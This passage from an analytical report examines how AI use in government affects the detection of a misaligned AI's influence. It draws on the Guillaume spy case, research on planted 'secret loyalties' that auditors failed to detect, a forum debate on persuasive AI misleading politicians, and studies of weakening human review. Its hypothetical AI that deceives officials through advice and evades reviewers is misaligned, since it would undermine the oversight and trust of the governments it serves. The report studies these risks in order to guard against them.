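The case of Günter Guillaume shows how people can react to such an insider. The Willy Brandt Biography's *Guillaume, Günter* records that he came to West Germany in 1956 on assignment for the East German Ministry for State Security. He began working in the chancellor's office in 1969 and joined Chancellor Willy Brandt's personal staff in 1972. Police arrested him in April 1974, and Brandt resigned within two weeks. The comparison to AI is this report's illustration of the reply and does not come from these sources.

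Chancellors had always had aides, but nobody took this as a reason to overlook Guillaume, an aide to Brandt who worked for East Germany. Reuters (1974) reported that Brandt took full responsibility for the security lapse. According to TIME's *WEST GERMANY* (1974), he might have stayed in office if he had blamed the aides who hired Guillaume despite warnings from the security police.

TIME reported that most experts saw the scandal as the proximate cause of Brandt's fall, but it was not the only reason. His party had lost ground in state and city elections, his promised reforms had stalled, and he had talked of resigning since January. German History in Documents and Images' *Willy Brandt with his Successor Helmut Schmidt (May 16, 1974)* also points to his general weariness and his alleged vulnerability to blackmail. Tens of thousands of people marched to keep Brandt in office, so the response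 to the discovery was not simply a closing of ranks against East Germany.

The comparison between Guillaume and a misaligned AI fails in several places. Guillaume served a rival state, so once people knew who he worked for, they knew what he had done wrong, but a misaligned AI might serve nobody. *How do secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations* distinguishes loyalties that someone deliberately plants in a model from motives that arise by accident. Guillaume resembles only a model with a planted loyalty, because in both cases there is a human culprit to find.

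The way investigators caught him is even less encouraging, because the proof came from his handlers' messages rather than anything odd in his advice. His colleagues had worked beside him for years. West German intelligence had deciphered and kept East German radio messages from the 1950s, including birthday greetings and congratulations on the birth of a son, and years later investigators matched these to the Guillaume family. An AI system whose aims arose by accident has no handlers whose messages could expose it. Even planted loyalties can be hard to find. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes an experiment in which auditors could not tell models that had them from ordinary ones.

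Removing Guillaume took one arrest, and the chancellor's office could carry on without him. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), which applies ideas from personnel security to AI, acknowledges profound differences between humans and AI. One difference is that the same model can work in many offices at once. If a government discovered that a model twenty ministries relied on had its own agenda, it would have to choose between keeping a system it could not trust and stopping much of its work.

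## The case for watching authority and accountability instead

A third view holds that people should ask who holds power, who can contest a decision and who answers for it. On this view, AI involvement was never a good warning sign, so people lose little if routine use weakens it. If the transport ministry closes a railway line, residents can demand the line's passenger figures, a court can check whether the ministry followed the law, and the minister has to defend the closure in parliament. These checks work the same way whether an official or an AI system wrote the memo recommending the closure. They can also expose a false memo, because residents can count the passengers themselves.

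### AI in the hands of officials

The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders give the fullest version of this view. Their December 2025 essay on Schneier on Security says that AI enters government one task at a time, rather than as the single overlord of science fiction. They argue that AI increases the power of whoever uses it, so its effect depends on what that person or institution wants.

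Schneier and Sanders give the example of a US programme that pays vendors for using AI to quickly reject requests for medical treatment that the government considers wasteful. Critics called it a bounty on denying care. They point out that officials could equally use AI to approve necessary treatment sooner. A patient who knows only that AI handled her request therefore can't tell which policy it was used to carry out.

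Schneier on Security's *AI in Government* (2025) applies the same reasoning to the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Elon Musk unofficially led early in President Trump's second term. DOGE planned to use an AI tool to help eliminate about half of nearly 200,000 federal rules. Schneier and Sanders accept that AI is suited to finding outdated or redundant rules, a task that people in Ireland have done without a partisan aim. They object to the ideological aims behind DOGE's plan, and to the months when it was unclear who was in charge of DOGE or accountable for its actions. They want agencies to disclose each use of AI in detail, under rules that independent inspectors enforce.

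In *AI Is a Power Amplifier*, an interview on Schneier on Security, Schneier suggested replacing "AI" with "people" in the usual worries about bias and concentrated power. He also saw a limit to this substitution, because no government or party could hire enough people to match the volume of AI propaganda, and at some point a difference in degree becomes a difference in kind.

Sanders described a case in which the substitution fails. American presidents with authoritarian impulses have had to carry out their policies through layers of human bureaucracy, which takes time. If AI makes the decisions in those layers, one central instruction can change them all. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, from the legal research institute LawAI, describes such a system as a "cognitive proxy" that carries the president's preferences to every level of the executive. According to a talk published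 by LawAI, Lincoln used the telegraph to centralize military command, but human limitations still constrained what he and later presidents could do with new technology, and AI would remove those constraints. So anyone who wants to know who holds power in a ministry still has to ask how many of its decisions AI systems make, because no official may be in a position to refuse those decisions.

A misaligned AI poses a deeper problem for this version, which assumes that someone controls the tool. Schneier and Sanders would rather a legislator drafted bills with a trustworthy AI tool under his exclusive control than with help from corporate lobbyists. A misaligned tool is not trustworthy, and he may not really control it. Voters could then know who the legislator is, what he believes and who funds him, and still not know whose aims his bill serves.

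### An excuse for officials

Bill Browne reaches a similar conclusion from Australian cases in *AI has been a flimsy excuse for government laziness, underfunding and secrecy*, a November 2026 commentary in The Point. He accepts that a sufficiently powerful AI could escape its creators' limits, but thinks the more immediate danger is that AI gives officials an excuse for secretive and poor decisions. His example is Robodebt, an unlawful scheme that used automated data-matching to claim debts from welfare recipients. Automation made the scheme possible, but people chose it, and Browne argues that even an early version of ChatGPT could have spotted its flaw.

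In Tasmania, the planning minister backed a luxury hotel's bid for special planning status because of the jobs the company said it would create. The state Treasury questioned the numbers. Other officials replied that they found them "reasonable" after using Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. Browne doubts that Copilot was equipped for that kind of analysis, and he suspects that appeals to AI often serve to awe and deflect.

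The Tasmanian case supports his point about excuses, but it also shows that knowing about AI involvement can be useful. If the officials had said only that the numbers were reasonable, critics would have had less reason to doubt the check. Once critics learned that it relied on Copilot, they had reason to think it might be weak, though not that Copilot had an agenda. AI involvement may therefore be a fair sign of careless work, even where it does little to indicate a takeover.

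The excuse could also shield a misaligned AI from scrutiny without the AI having to arrange it. Officials who use a system to avoid blame have little reason to examine how it reached its answer, and they may resist anyone else who tries.

### Biased advisers

Some people accept that AI systems may have biases or aims of their own but think ordinary politics can cope. A commenter on the forum LessWrong argued this in reply to the post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*. The post imagines a politician in a similar position to the misled finance minister, except that her AI falsely tells her that a longtime adviser is undermining her.

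The commenter relied on the sceptic's comparison with human technical advisers, who are also biased but have not destroyed democracies. The commenter expected AI advisers to be a similar nuisance unless they became superintelligent at persuasion or decision-making, but had low confidence in this. On the largest questions, such as whether AI systems are misaligned, developers would probably restrict what the systems could say.

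The post's author replied that the comparison fails for stronger systems. In the post's scenario, AI outperforms people at every job they can do remotely and makes AI research 100 times faster. The author suggested that politicians have mostly judged human advisers' claims and incentives for themselves, and that such a system would do some of that judging for them.

The commenter then agreed that the temptation to defer to such a system on every question of strategy would be large, and explained that the original comparison concerned weaker systems. Their remaining disagreement was partly about words, since the commenter attributed the danger to the AI's competence rather than its persuasiveness. The author was less successful when asked for an example of a catastrophe that human advisers could not have caused, replying that many small decisions, such as distrusting one adviser, might be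 catastrophic together.

The comparison has a weakness even for present systems, because human advisers tend to make different mistakes from one another. Suppose a minister follows the majority of five advisers, each of whom is wrong on one question in five. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 6% of the time. If all five repeat the same AI model's answers, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, and their agreement makes the minister more confident than she should be.

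The post proposes a partial remedy for this. Governments could use AI systems with conflicting goals, set them up to catch each other's lies, and avoid giving any one system a memory that spans the whole government. The author doubts this would be enough. Politicians who see the systems contradict each other might get used to it or pick a favourite. Those who distrusted all the systems would work more slowly and might lose to rivals who didn't.

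### Human review on paper

Spatola (2026) observes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that having a person review an AI system's output is becoming the default accountability safeguard in US federal and state policy. Policymakers ask whether the reviewer can technically intervene before a decision is final. Spatola, a social psychologist, thinks they should also ask whether the reviewer is still in a position to notice a mistake.

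His main evidence is his own research, which found that people who got direct answers from AI, rather than help thinking the problem through, tended to rely on it more over time. When the system later gave them wrong guidance, this reliance made them worse at spotting even obvious errors. Spatola also cites an analysis from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, which found that explanations don't automatically solve the problem, but help when following them takes less effort than doing the task unaided and when people have a good reason to check.

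Spatola's article summarizes these findings but doesn't give their effect sizes. In another of his experiments, human experts still influenced people more than algorithms did. The article's results also seem to conflict with Anthropic's finding that experienced programmers interrupt their AI agent more often than new users do. The quick feedback that programmers get from running their code may explain the difference.

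Niu's account of human cover concerned officials who have doubts but sign because overriding the system is risky, while Spatola describes officials who no longer have those doubts. Deadlines and productivity targets add to the problem by making it reasonable to defer. A reviewer who had to approve 60 benefit decisions in a seven-hour day would have seven minutes for each. If reading a file properly took half an hour, she could examine only 14. She would have the legal power to overturn all 60, and her signature would not show which files she had examined.

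Spatola therefore wants agencies to test whether reviewers can still detect failures after using a system for a long time, and to make sure they can overrule it in practice. An agency could test detection by planting known errors among the real cases. If reviewers caught 90 of 100 planted errors in their first month and 40 of 100 a year later, the agency would know its safeguard had weakened, even though a person had signed every file. The test would probably overstate the reviewers' ability to catch deliberate deception, since a capable misaligned AI would choose falsehoods that are harder to spot than a planted mistake.

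### The autopen dispute

American politicians have recently fought over who was really deciding in a case involving a far simpler machine, the autopen. It reproduces a person's signature, and presidents have used one for decades to keep up with their paperwork. In *Whether the President May Sign a Bill* (2005), the Justice Department advised that a subordinate may use an autopen to sign a bill that the president has approved and decided to sign. The device still made some people uneasy because anyone with access to it might exercise presidential power without leaving a clear record, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Autopen* (2025).

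According to CBS News' *Probe into autopen use by Biden and aides closed*, President Trump ordered an investigation in June 2025 into what he called a conspiracy to conceal former President Joe Biden's cognitive decline. That October, the Republican-led House Oversight Committee alleged in *Oversight Committee Releases Report on the Biden Autopen Presidency* (2025) that Biden's aides had exercised presidential authority and facilitated executive actions without his direct authorization. Brown and Cappelletti (2025), in *Republicans unveil report advancing contested claims suggesting White House officials enacted policies*, found no concrete evidence in the committee's report that aides had conspired to enact policies without Biden's knowledge. Biden said he had made the decisions himself, and Democrats on the committee called the investigation a distraction.

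The autopen itself was mostly not the issue, although one Republican congressman proposed banning it for bills, executive orders and pardons. In Fox News' *DOJ continues Biden autopen probe*, a senior Justice Department official called a president's use of an autopen "established law". Rabinowitz and Reid (2026) reported in *Justice Department autopen investigation isn’t over yet, official says* that prosecutors were examining whether aides had gone beyond what Biden authorized. But a source told CBS News that prosecutors had closed the case because they could not find a legal basis for pursuing it.

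Pegah Moradi, a researcher at Cornell University, connects the dispute to AI in The Hill's *Biden's autopen controversy says more about AI than you might think*. She worries that automation can bypass the process that gives a signature its meaning. This report, not Moradi, compares the dispute to a hidden AI agenda, but the dispute offers some support for watching authority. After decades of routine autopen use, people still cared who was using it and on whose orders. The accusers objected even though they used similar tools themselves. Trump had acknowledged using an autopen for unimportant papers, and Moradi notes that the committee's chairman put digital signatures on subpoena notices for the investigation itself.

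But both parties accepted that the president has to make the decisions, and they still disagreed over whether Biden had made them. The committee complained that White House records were too lax to trace some decisions, and it proposed treating autopen actions as void unless evidence showed that Biden had taken them. Better records might have settled more of the argument, though perhaps not for everyone, since each party had an interest in the answer.

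Records would help less against a misaligned AI that works by giving advice, because advice, unlike an autopen, can change what an official wants to sign. A complete file could expose an aide who signed without permission, or an AI agent that acted without a request, but it would show the deceived finance minister exercising her authority in the normal way.

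## How much of government work AI now touches

The argument from routine use assumes that traces of AI turn up in many innocent decisions. Counting those decisions directly would require watching every official work, so the evidence is indirect. It comes from published documents, interviews with staff, and governments' own lists and rules, and it is much better on drafting than on higher levels of AI involvement.

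### Traces in published documents

Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026), in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, searched for AI-written text in 3,068 public documents from ten US and Chinese sources. They used documents from 2021, before chatbots were widely available, as a baseline for documents from 2024 to April 2026. Pangram, a commercial detector, split each document into passages and classified each one, which gave the share of the document it judged AI-written. The researchers averaged these shares within each source, then averaged the sources for each country.

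In 2021 the averages were close to zero in every source. By 2026 they had reached 0.05 for the United States (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.11) and 0.07 for China (0.02 to 0.12). Four of the ten sources individually showed statistically significant signs of AI-assisted writing, with intervals that excluded zero.

| Source | Documents from 2026 | AI share in 2024 | AI share in 2026 (95% interval) |
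|---|---|---|---|
| *PLA Daily*, Chinese army newspaper (commentary) | 100 | 0.01 | 0.14 (0.09 to 0.21) |
| Cyberspace Administration of China, internet regulator | 100 | 0.02 | 0.13 (0.07 to 0.19) |
| Chinese science ministry (work briefings) | 42 | 0.03 | 0.11 (0.02 to 0.21) |
| Chinese official policy commentary | 100 | 0.00 | 0.01 (0.00 to 0.02) |
| China's State Council (formal documents) | 19 | 0.00 | 0.01 (0.00 to 0.02) |
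| Other Chinese ministries (formal documents) | 65 | 0.00 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.01) |
| *Military Review*, US Army journal | 35 | 0.01 | 0.10 (0.04 to 0.17) |
| DARPA, US defence research agency (news) | 13 | 0.00 | 0.08 (0.00 to 0.20) |
| Federal Register, US rules and notices | 86 | 0.00 | 0.01 (0.00 to 0.03) |
| White House science office (news) | 5 | 0.00 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.00) |

Atkinson and O'Bryan conclude that AI text in US government writing appears downstream of policy work, in essays on Army doctrine and accounts of finished research. They place the Chinese AI text closer to policy, because the internet regulator writes many of the country's rules on generative AI. The conclusion about China is doubtful because their sample from the regulator mixes rules with news and commentary, and one document that Pangram classified as entirely AI-written was a commentary praising new digital services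 for foreign visitors. Pangram found little or no AI text in formal documents from the State Council and the other ministries, or in the Federal Register. In both countries, it found AI text mainly in writing about government work and hardly any in legally binding documents.

The zero for the White House science office is weak evidence because it rests on five documents. If one release in five were AI-written, five releases picked at random would still all be human-written about a third of the time. The confidence interval doesn't reflect this uncertainty because the researchers calculated it by repeatedly drawing new samples from the same five documents, and samples drawn from five zeros always average zero. The Federal Register result is stronger, although one notice in that sample, which reorganized the health department's information office, scored 0.51.

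These averages limit how common heavily AI-written documents can be. If the mean is 0.05, at most one document in ten can be half AI text or more, because a higher share would push the mean above 0.05 even if every other document scored zero. In the earlier invented example of dilution, if 10% of innocent decisions had traces of AI, a decision with traces would have about a 0.9% chance of having been steered, nine times the starting probability. So if heavily AI-written text were the only trace of AI, an investigator would still learn something from finding it. Light traces could be far more common, because the mean would also be 0.05 if one passage in twenty were AI-written in every document.

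Published text also shows only a small part of what officials do. If an official asks a chatbot which of twelve railway lines to close and then writes the memo herself, Pangram cannot detect the chatbot's role. The researchers never see internal emails and briefings. Atkinson and O'Bryan acknowledge that their method cannot yet distinguish drafting from editing or summarizing, and that writers can evade detectors by paraphrasing.

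Detectors also mistake some human writing for AI text. Earlier research found that they wrongly flagged non-native English writers more often than others, and there is little independent testing of Pangram in Chinese. The near-zero scores for 2021 suggest that false alarms don't explain most of the rise. Pangram's maker partly funded the study, though the researchers chose the detector because independent evaluations had rated it the strongest on the market.

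### Drafting in legislatures

Interviews can reveal AI use that leaves no trace in a published text, but they produce few numbers. In August 2026 Politico reported that AI-drafted bills were straining the US House of Representatives' Office of Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers turn members' ideas into legal text. According to *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026), Politico interviewed eight current and former officials who had worked in or with the office. Four congressional staffers involved in drafting told Politico that AI use was becoming routine in the House. One person who had advised the office claimed that its lawyers take longer to repair an AI draft than to write the bill themselves.

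The Insider's *Сотрудники Конгресса США массово пишут законопроекты через ChatGPT и Claude*, a Russian-language account of the same reporting, describes some of the errors. One draft, for example, defines "state" as one of the fifty states, which shuts the District of Columbia and Indian reservations out of a federal programme. Other drafts cite the wrong parts of the US Code. Nobody had yet identified a wholly AI-written bill among those either chamber had voted on. This is partly to be expected if the office does its job, because lawyers can rewrite a chatbot's draft before it reaches a vote. A detector would then find little sign of AI in the final text, even if the chatbot had supplied the idea.

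*Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel* (Burke, 2025), testimony that the head of the office gave in April 2025, reports that the office received 5,623 requests for legislation in the first 60 days of the Congress that began that January, up 72% from 3,271 in the same days of the previous Congress. Press accounts of the strain often cite the 72% rise, and Gizmodo's *It's Absolutely Terrifying* presents it as the increase for 2025 over two years earlier, though it covers only those 60 days.

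Burke presented the rise as the continuation of a trend. He did not attribute it to AI, which he mentioned only as something his office was working with others to understand. Members introduced 6,536 bills in the Congress that began in 2015 and 9,709 in the one that began in 2021, an increase of about 49%, and ChatGPT came out only in the last weeks of that period. A new president whose party controlled both chambers also took office during the 60 days, which gave members another reason to ask for bills. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) attributes part of the present strain to the long decline in Congress's ability to have experts work on policy before it becomes law.

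The count also doesn't separate requests that came with an AI draft from those that came as a few lines in an email. AI could even lower the count if members who were tired of waiting introduced AI-generated bills without consulting the office. So the 72% rise doesn't measure AI use, and the claim that AI drafting is common in the House depends on what staff report. Since the subject is still taboo in Congress, staff may be using AI more than they admit.

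Decker's summary of his own research, *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, supports the staffers' account of adoption. He found that AI use had spread widely among members, largely because staff brought it with them when they changed offices, but that members proposed the same kinds of bills as before and were no more productive. AI-written speeches were substantially more socially progressive, even after he controlled for the legislator's ideology. Staff may turn to AI for particular kinds of speech, and models can pick up a political lean without anyone intending it, so the difference doesn't prove an agenda. But it does show that a consistent lean can enter political work through routine use, and that a researcher can find it by comparing many texts.

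Some legislative staff already use AI for more than writing. A Republican aide told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that he writes appropriations amendments with Copilot. The subcommittee he works for had also used AI to suggest hearing witnesses and help write questions for them. Choosing witnesses determines whose evidence lawmakers hear, so suggesting them belongs on the advising rung even if nobody thinks of it as policy advice.

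McQue's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* gives a clearer example from Vermont. Monique Priestley, a Democratic state representative, used AI tools to examine how other states protect the data they hold. The search led her to a California law. She contacted a digital-rights group about it, then introduced a bill based on it. Priestley discusses her proposals with another person and says she never relies fully on the tools. AI still helped determine which law she used as a model, but a reader of the finished bill would see only its resemblance to California's.

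Legislatures elsewhere use AI for similar tasks. *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the Italian Senate has described using AI to group similar amendments and flag possible filibusters. New Zealand's law-drafting office tested using AI to write first drafts of the notes that explain each clause of a bill.

Party groups have built their own tools. The Republican Study Committee, a group of conservative House Republicans, developed the Byrd Bot to test ideas against the Byrd Rule, which lets senators remove non-budget provisions from certain budget bills. Townhall's *Congressional Lawyers Buried Under AI-Generated Legislation* (2026) reports that the bot also suggests changes to the text. A party that adopts such a suggestion lets AI influence what it proposes, but only within a task that the party chose and can check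 against a published rule.

Official figures on access are easier to interpret than the 72%, but they don't measure how much staff use AI. Senate staff can choose between Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT, according to Roll Call's *Congress has been slow on AI. This staffer tried his own thing* (2026). The Senate's sergeant-at-arms requested $2.8 million for licences in the 2027 fiscal year, and her team was assessing the risks of about 40 AI tools. A licence costs the same however much a staffer uses the chatbot.

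### Advice and drafting in ministries

The UK government's Consult tool shows how easily AI help with reading becomes advice. In 2025 officials had to review more than 50,000 submissions on water sector reform. The government told Stokel-Walker that Consult sorted them into themes in about two hours for £240, and that experts then spent 22 hours checking the results.

Those 22 hours come to about 1.6 seconds per submission, so the experts cannot have read them all and must have checked the themes or a sample. A minister who reads the results learns what the public thinks through categories that an AI system produced. If the system put one awkward complaint about water companies under a broad theme such as "customer service", the experts might well miss it. Ruth Fox, director of the Hansard Society, which studies Parliament, told Stokel-Walker that officials are aware of the need for people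 to validate the themes.

In July 2025, Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, ordered every state agency to use AI software from Vulcan Technologies, a company founded that year, as part of an effort to cut regulation by a third. McQue reports that the software scans existing rules and guidance for text to streamline, and that Vulcan also advertises its ability to write new legal text with supporting citations. Youngkin has since left office, and his order doesn't show how many of the software's suggestions officials accepted. While agencies were following the order, an investigator who discovered that AI had contributed to a rule's repeal would have learned only that the agency had complied.

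The US Department of Transportation reportedly planned to go further and use Google's Gemini to speed up deregulation, including by drafting supporting text for new rules. A department lawyer described the plan, according to ProPublica's reporting, which Stokel-Walker cites. Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, warned that judges could strike down rules if agencies cut corners on the required procedures. That legal risk gives the department a reason to check AI drafts carefully.

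The near-zero score for the Federal Register doesn't refute the plan. Atkinson and O'Bryan collected only documents containing terms such as "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning", and many transport rules would not mention these. A rule that officials began drafting in early 2026 might also not have come out by April.

The broadest official count in the United States is the inventory of AI use cases that federal agencies must publish. Atkinson and O'Bryan put the 2024 inventory at over 2,000 uses and cite an April 2026 Nextgov report that agencies listed over 3,000 for 2025, roughly 50% more. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt, as are national-security uses at other agencies. The AI text in *Military Review* suggests that some people who write for the Army use chatbots, a use that wouldn't appear in any public inventory.

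The total is also a poor measure of how many decisions AI touches. One entry might be a chatbot open to a whole department and another a model that a single laboratory uses to sort images, and auditors have found the inventories incomplete. Spending figures have a similar limitation. Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2026), in *AI and the Public Sector*, counts more than 1,500 UK public-sector AI contracts worth a reported £3.35 billion, and their total value grew by more than 800% between 2018 and 2025. Governments are buying AI quickly, but a contract for reading medical scans adds to this figure even though it has nothing to do with advising ministers.

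### Ireland's restrictions

Irish government departments have tried to keep some work free of AI. *Government departments are using AI* (The Irish Times, April 2026) reported ministers' answers to questions from Ged Nash, a Labour member of parliament. Micheál Martin, the prime minister, said his department does not use AI for speeches, social media posts or replies to parliamentary questions. The finance department allows AI as an aid but bars staff from using it to generate ministerial speeches or memos for the government. The health department bars staff from using generative AI for official work without an approved business case.

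Other departments allow more. Transport department staff may not use AI to draft replies to parliament or the public, but may use it for first drafts of some other official documents. The enterprise department permits AI for research, first drafts and decision support, provided staff take full responsibility for the result. In August, Hosford (2026) reported in *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs* that departments still forbade civil servants to generate answers with AI, but let them use certain tools. TDs are members of the Dáil, the lower house of the Irish parliament.

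Ireland's example shows that a government can still prohibit AI in one kind of document. The rule "no AI in parliamentary answers" is as simple as Schelling's "no gas", while "only as an aid" is not. Where staff generally follow the simple rule, AI text in an answer would at least show that someone had broken it, so it would regain some of its value as a warning sign.

The rule still allows many levels of AI involvement. In the enterprise department, a civil servant could ask a chatbot which policy to recommend and then write the recommendation without further help. The ministers were also describing their own departments' policies, which is weaker evidence than an independent check of what staff do.

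Practice in local government looks less strict. Mark Ward, a TD, asked South Dublin County Council whether it was using AI after he noticed odd language in its replies. According to The Echo's *‘We do not use ‘AI’ to generate automated responses’*, he told the Dáil the council had answered that 25 staff used AI to generate content, including responses to elected members. The council denied sending automated responses. It said that staff handle each query and a manager approves the reply, and that some staff can use Copilot as a support tool. Both accounts can be true, since a reply drafted with Copilot is not automated if a person approves it.

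Departments that write their own answers may still have to answer questions written by AI. Irish TDs submitted 50,012 parliamentary questions in 2026 up to the summer, compared with 40,466 in the same period of 2025. The Journal's *Oireachtas officials had to overhaul the system for TDs to ask questions* (2026) reports a 19% increase, but its counts show about 24%. Parliament introduced a new submission system to ease pressure that The Journal attributes to AI use. One TD submitted 5,203 of the questions and did not deny using AI, but nobody has counted how many of the total were written by a chatbot.

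Politicians who want to limit AI may also use it. In June 2026, members of the European Parliament from Fianna Fáil, one of Ireland's governing parties, proposed restricting AI in speeches and policy work. According to The Irish Times' *Fianna Fáil MEPs propose AI guidelines restricting use in speeches and policy* (2026), Barry Andrews used AI to help write the draft proposal.

### Common, rare and unmeasured rungs

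The evidence is uneven across levels of AI involvement, and use is hardest to measure at the levels where an AI system has the most influence.

| Rung | How common in government | How fast it is changing |
|---|---|---|
| Editing a text | Tools are widely available, but detectors cannot separate editing from drafting | Unmeasured |
| Drafting a text | Becoming routine in the US House, by staff accounts; rare in the formal documents that Atkinson and O'Bryan sampled | Rising quickly in several sources since 2024 |
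| Advising on a choice | Documented in several countries, without a count of the decisions affected | Unmeasured, though the US inventory of all AI uses grew by about half in a year |
| Making the choice | Not covered by the figures on text, licences or spending | Unmeasured |
| Starting an action nobody requested | Not covered by adoption statistics, because no official adopts it | Unmeasured |

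Even for drafting, the trend is too short to project with confidence. In *Military Review*, the average AI share rose from 0.01 in 2024 to 0.04 in 2025 and 0.10 in 2026. It would pass 0.6 in two years if it kept multiplying by 2.5 each year, but would take more than eight years if it grew by 0.06 a year. In *PLA Daily*, the share rose from 0.01 to 0.16 in one year and then fell to 0.14, so adoption can level off well below saturation.

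The premise that traces of AI are everywhere is therefore plausible for draft bills in the US House, but still looks false for formal rules and notices. Nobody knows whether it holds for advice, which is how the AI system misled the finance minister in the earlier example. As Priestley's bill shows, advice leaves few traces outside the chat log. People may miss an AI system's influence through advice because they never see it, whether or not they are used to seeing AI elsewhere.

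## Whether people object less as AI assistance becomes familiar

An official who takes advice from a chatbot usually leaves no public trace, but people sometimes find out from an interview, carelessly pasted text or a photograph taken on a train. If the argument from routine use is right, these discoveries should cause less trouble as AI help becomes more familiar. Four episodes between August 2025 and November 2026, and an experiment with 3,600 people in early 2026, show that people still object to AI in politics, but it is much harder to establish whether they object less than they used to.

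### Four episodes

The cases range from feedback on a speech to a post that, on paper, gives an AI system authority over public contracts.

| Episode | Rung | Reaction | Official response | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish prime minister Ulf Kristersson says he consults chatbots (August 2025) | Advising on a choice | Critics object that nobody voted for a chatbot | He asks general questions and enters nothing sensitive | Public debate about AI in government |
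| Albania appoints Diella, an AI "minister" for public procurement (September 2025) | Making the choice, at least by title | The opposition calls it unconstitutional | The avatar introduces itself to parliament | An actor sues over her face and voice |
| US Representative Anna Paulina Luna's office files unedited chatbot text (June 2026) | Drafting a text | Mockery in the press and online | Most staff use AI, and it only checked spelling | A corrected summary |
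| A passenger photographs an aide to UK prime minister Andy Burnham using ChatGPT on a speech (November 2026) | Editing a text, with some advice | Criticism from the opposition | The draft already existed | A statement from Downing Street |

Kristersson disclosed his AI use himself. VnExpress's *AI in government?* (2025) reports that he told the business newspaper Dagens Industri he often used AI for a second opinion, asking what others had done and whether the government should think the complete opposite. UNN, a Ukrainian news agency that relayed The Guardian's coverage, reported that he had been criticized and put the complaint "We didn't vote for ChatGPT" in its headline. His spokesman, Tom Samuelsson, answered that no sensitive information ended up in the chatbots. This addresses the worry about leaks but not the complaint about votes, because a chatbot can change a prime minister's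 mind about a policy without learning any secrets.

Albania's government advertised its AI system, Diella. Vladimir Shokov of the Bulgarian news agency BTA describes Diella's speech to parliament, the opposition's claim that the appointment was unconstitutional, and the jokes that circulated online. Anila Bisha, the actor whose face and voice the avatar uses, sued the Council of Ministers, the state IT agency, the company that helped produce the avatar, and Prime Minister Edi Rama. According to the German broadcaster DW, she sought €1 million in moral damages and asked the court to suspend the use of her image until it ruled. The newspaper Tirana Times warned of "governance by appearance", in which a government uses innovation to mask corruption instead of confronting it.

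These critics asked whether the constitution allowed Diella's appointment, who would answer for it and whose face it used. None of them suggested that Diella had plans of its own for the contracts. Albanians held larger protests, but against their human rulers. Charter 97, a Belarusian news site, reports that the opposition demanded the government's resignation in a dispute over the alleged misuse of public funds. In October 2026, after weeks of student-led protests against the government, opposition lawmakers set off flares in parliament. This fits the view that people should watch authority and accountability, and often do. It doesn't test whether Albanians would overlook a hostile AI, since nobody had grounds to think Diella was one.

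The American episode began when one of Luna's staff mistakenly pasted a chatbot's answer into the public summary of an amendment to the annual defence bill, including a time stamp and the words "Claude responded", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026). Luna first replied on X, "Not a shocker. Most staff use it." She later edited the reply to say that her staff had only checked the summary's spelling and grammar, according to Mediaite's *House Republican Pressed on Accusations She Used AI*. That explanation fits poorly, because the words "Claude responded" introduced a description of the amendment, which looks more like a summary than a list of corrections. She also told a reporter that she had teased her staff for summarizing on Claude, and later told The Washington Post that there was nothing illegal about a summary.

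Luna's critics placed her higher on the ladder than the evidence supported, just as she had placed herself too low. The New Republic's *MAGA Congresswoman Caught Using AI to Write National Security Bill* claims more in its title than the pasted text shows, since that text came from the summary and Luna denied that AI had written the amendment. Cooper (2026), in *C'mon, you don't need an AI to check your spelling*, mocked her spell-check defence.

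The last episode involved less AI than Luna's but a more senior politician. A fellow passenger took the photographs while Burnham's aide was on a train before the Welsh Labour conference, and the Mail on Sunday published them. Lloyd (2026), in *No 10 says PM writes ‘most of his own speeches’*, reports that the aide had asked ChatGPT how to make the address "a little more emotive". The Journal's *Burnham writes 'most' of his speeches, Downing Street says* quotes part of the answer, in which the chatbot chose one passage over another because the passage moved from miners to their families and then to the wider community. That choice is a small piece of advice about what a prime minister should say, so the case goes partly beyond the editing rung.

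Downing Street replied that Burnham writes most of his own speeches and that the aide had wanted feedback on a finished draft. According to The Straits Times' *PM's speeches are mostly all his own work, says UK government*, the Press Association reported that none of ChatGPT's suggestions reached the final speech. Listeners could not have checked this from the speech alone. Burnham talked about miners' choirs, clubs and trade unions, or at least the Welsh workplaces that created them, but a Labour leader speaking in Cardiff would be unlikely to need a chatbot to suggest those subjects.

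### Defences that admit as little as possible

Politicians would have little reason to play down AI help if they believed that nobody minded it. Yet Luna cited spell-checking, Downing Street cited feedback that the speechwriter did not use, and Kristersson's spokesman cited general considerations. All three admitted some AI use while denying a more serious kind. The politicians or their advisers evidently thought that the public would tolerate AI as an assistant but object to it as a ghostwriter or co-ruler.

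Of all of them, Luna came closest to the argument from routine use when she first replied that "most staff use it," which she offered as a reason for nobody to be surprised. If familiarity were enough to excuse AI use in mid-2026, she could have stopped there. Instead she added that AI had been used only on the summary, and the press mocked her anyway. But she also joked about the episode and recommended Claude to the reporter who questioned her, which suggests she did not fear for her seat.

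The size of the reaction also did not match how much influence the AI could have. An aide's request for a more emotive speech drew criticism from the opposition and a statement from the prime minister's office. Representative Mike Flood, a Nebraska Republican, told The Washington Post that while working on a housing bill he had asked a chatbot where private equity firms were buying up family homes. Senator Tommy Tuberville of Alabama said he spent long drives asking ChatGPT about Medicare and Medicaid, and compared it to talking to an expert. Answers to such questions could influence a law more than a few warmer sentences influence a conference speech. But the Burnham story included a photograph with an open bottle of prosecco in it, while both men volunteered their information for an article about Congress in general.

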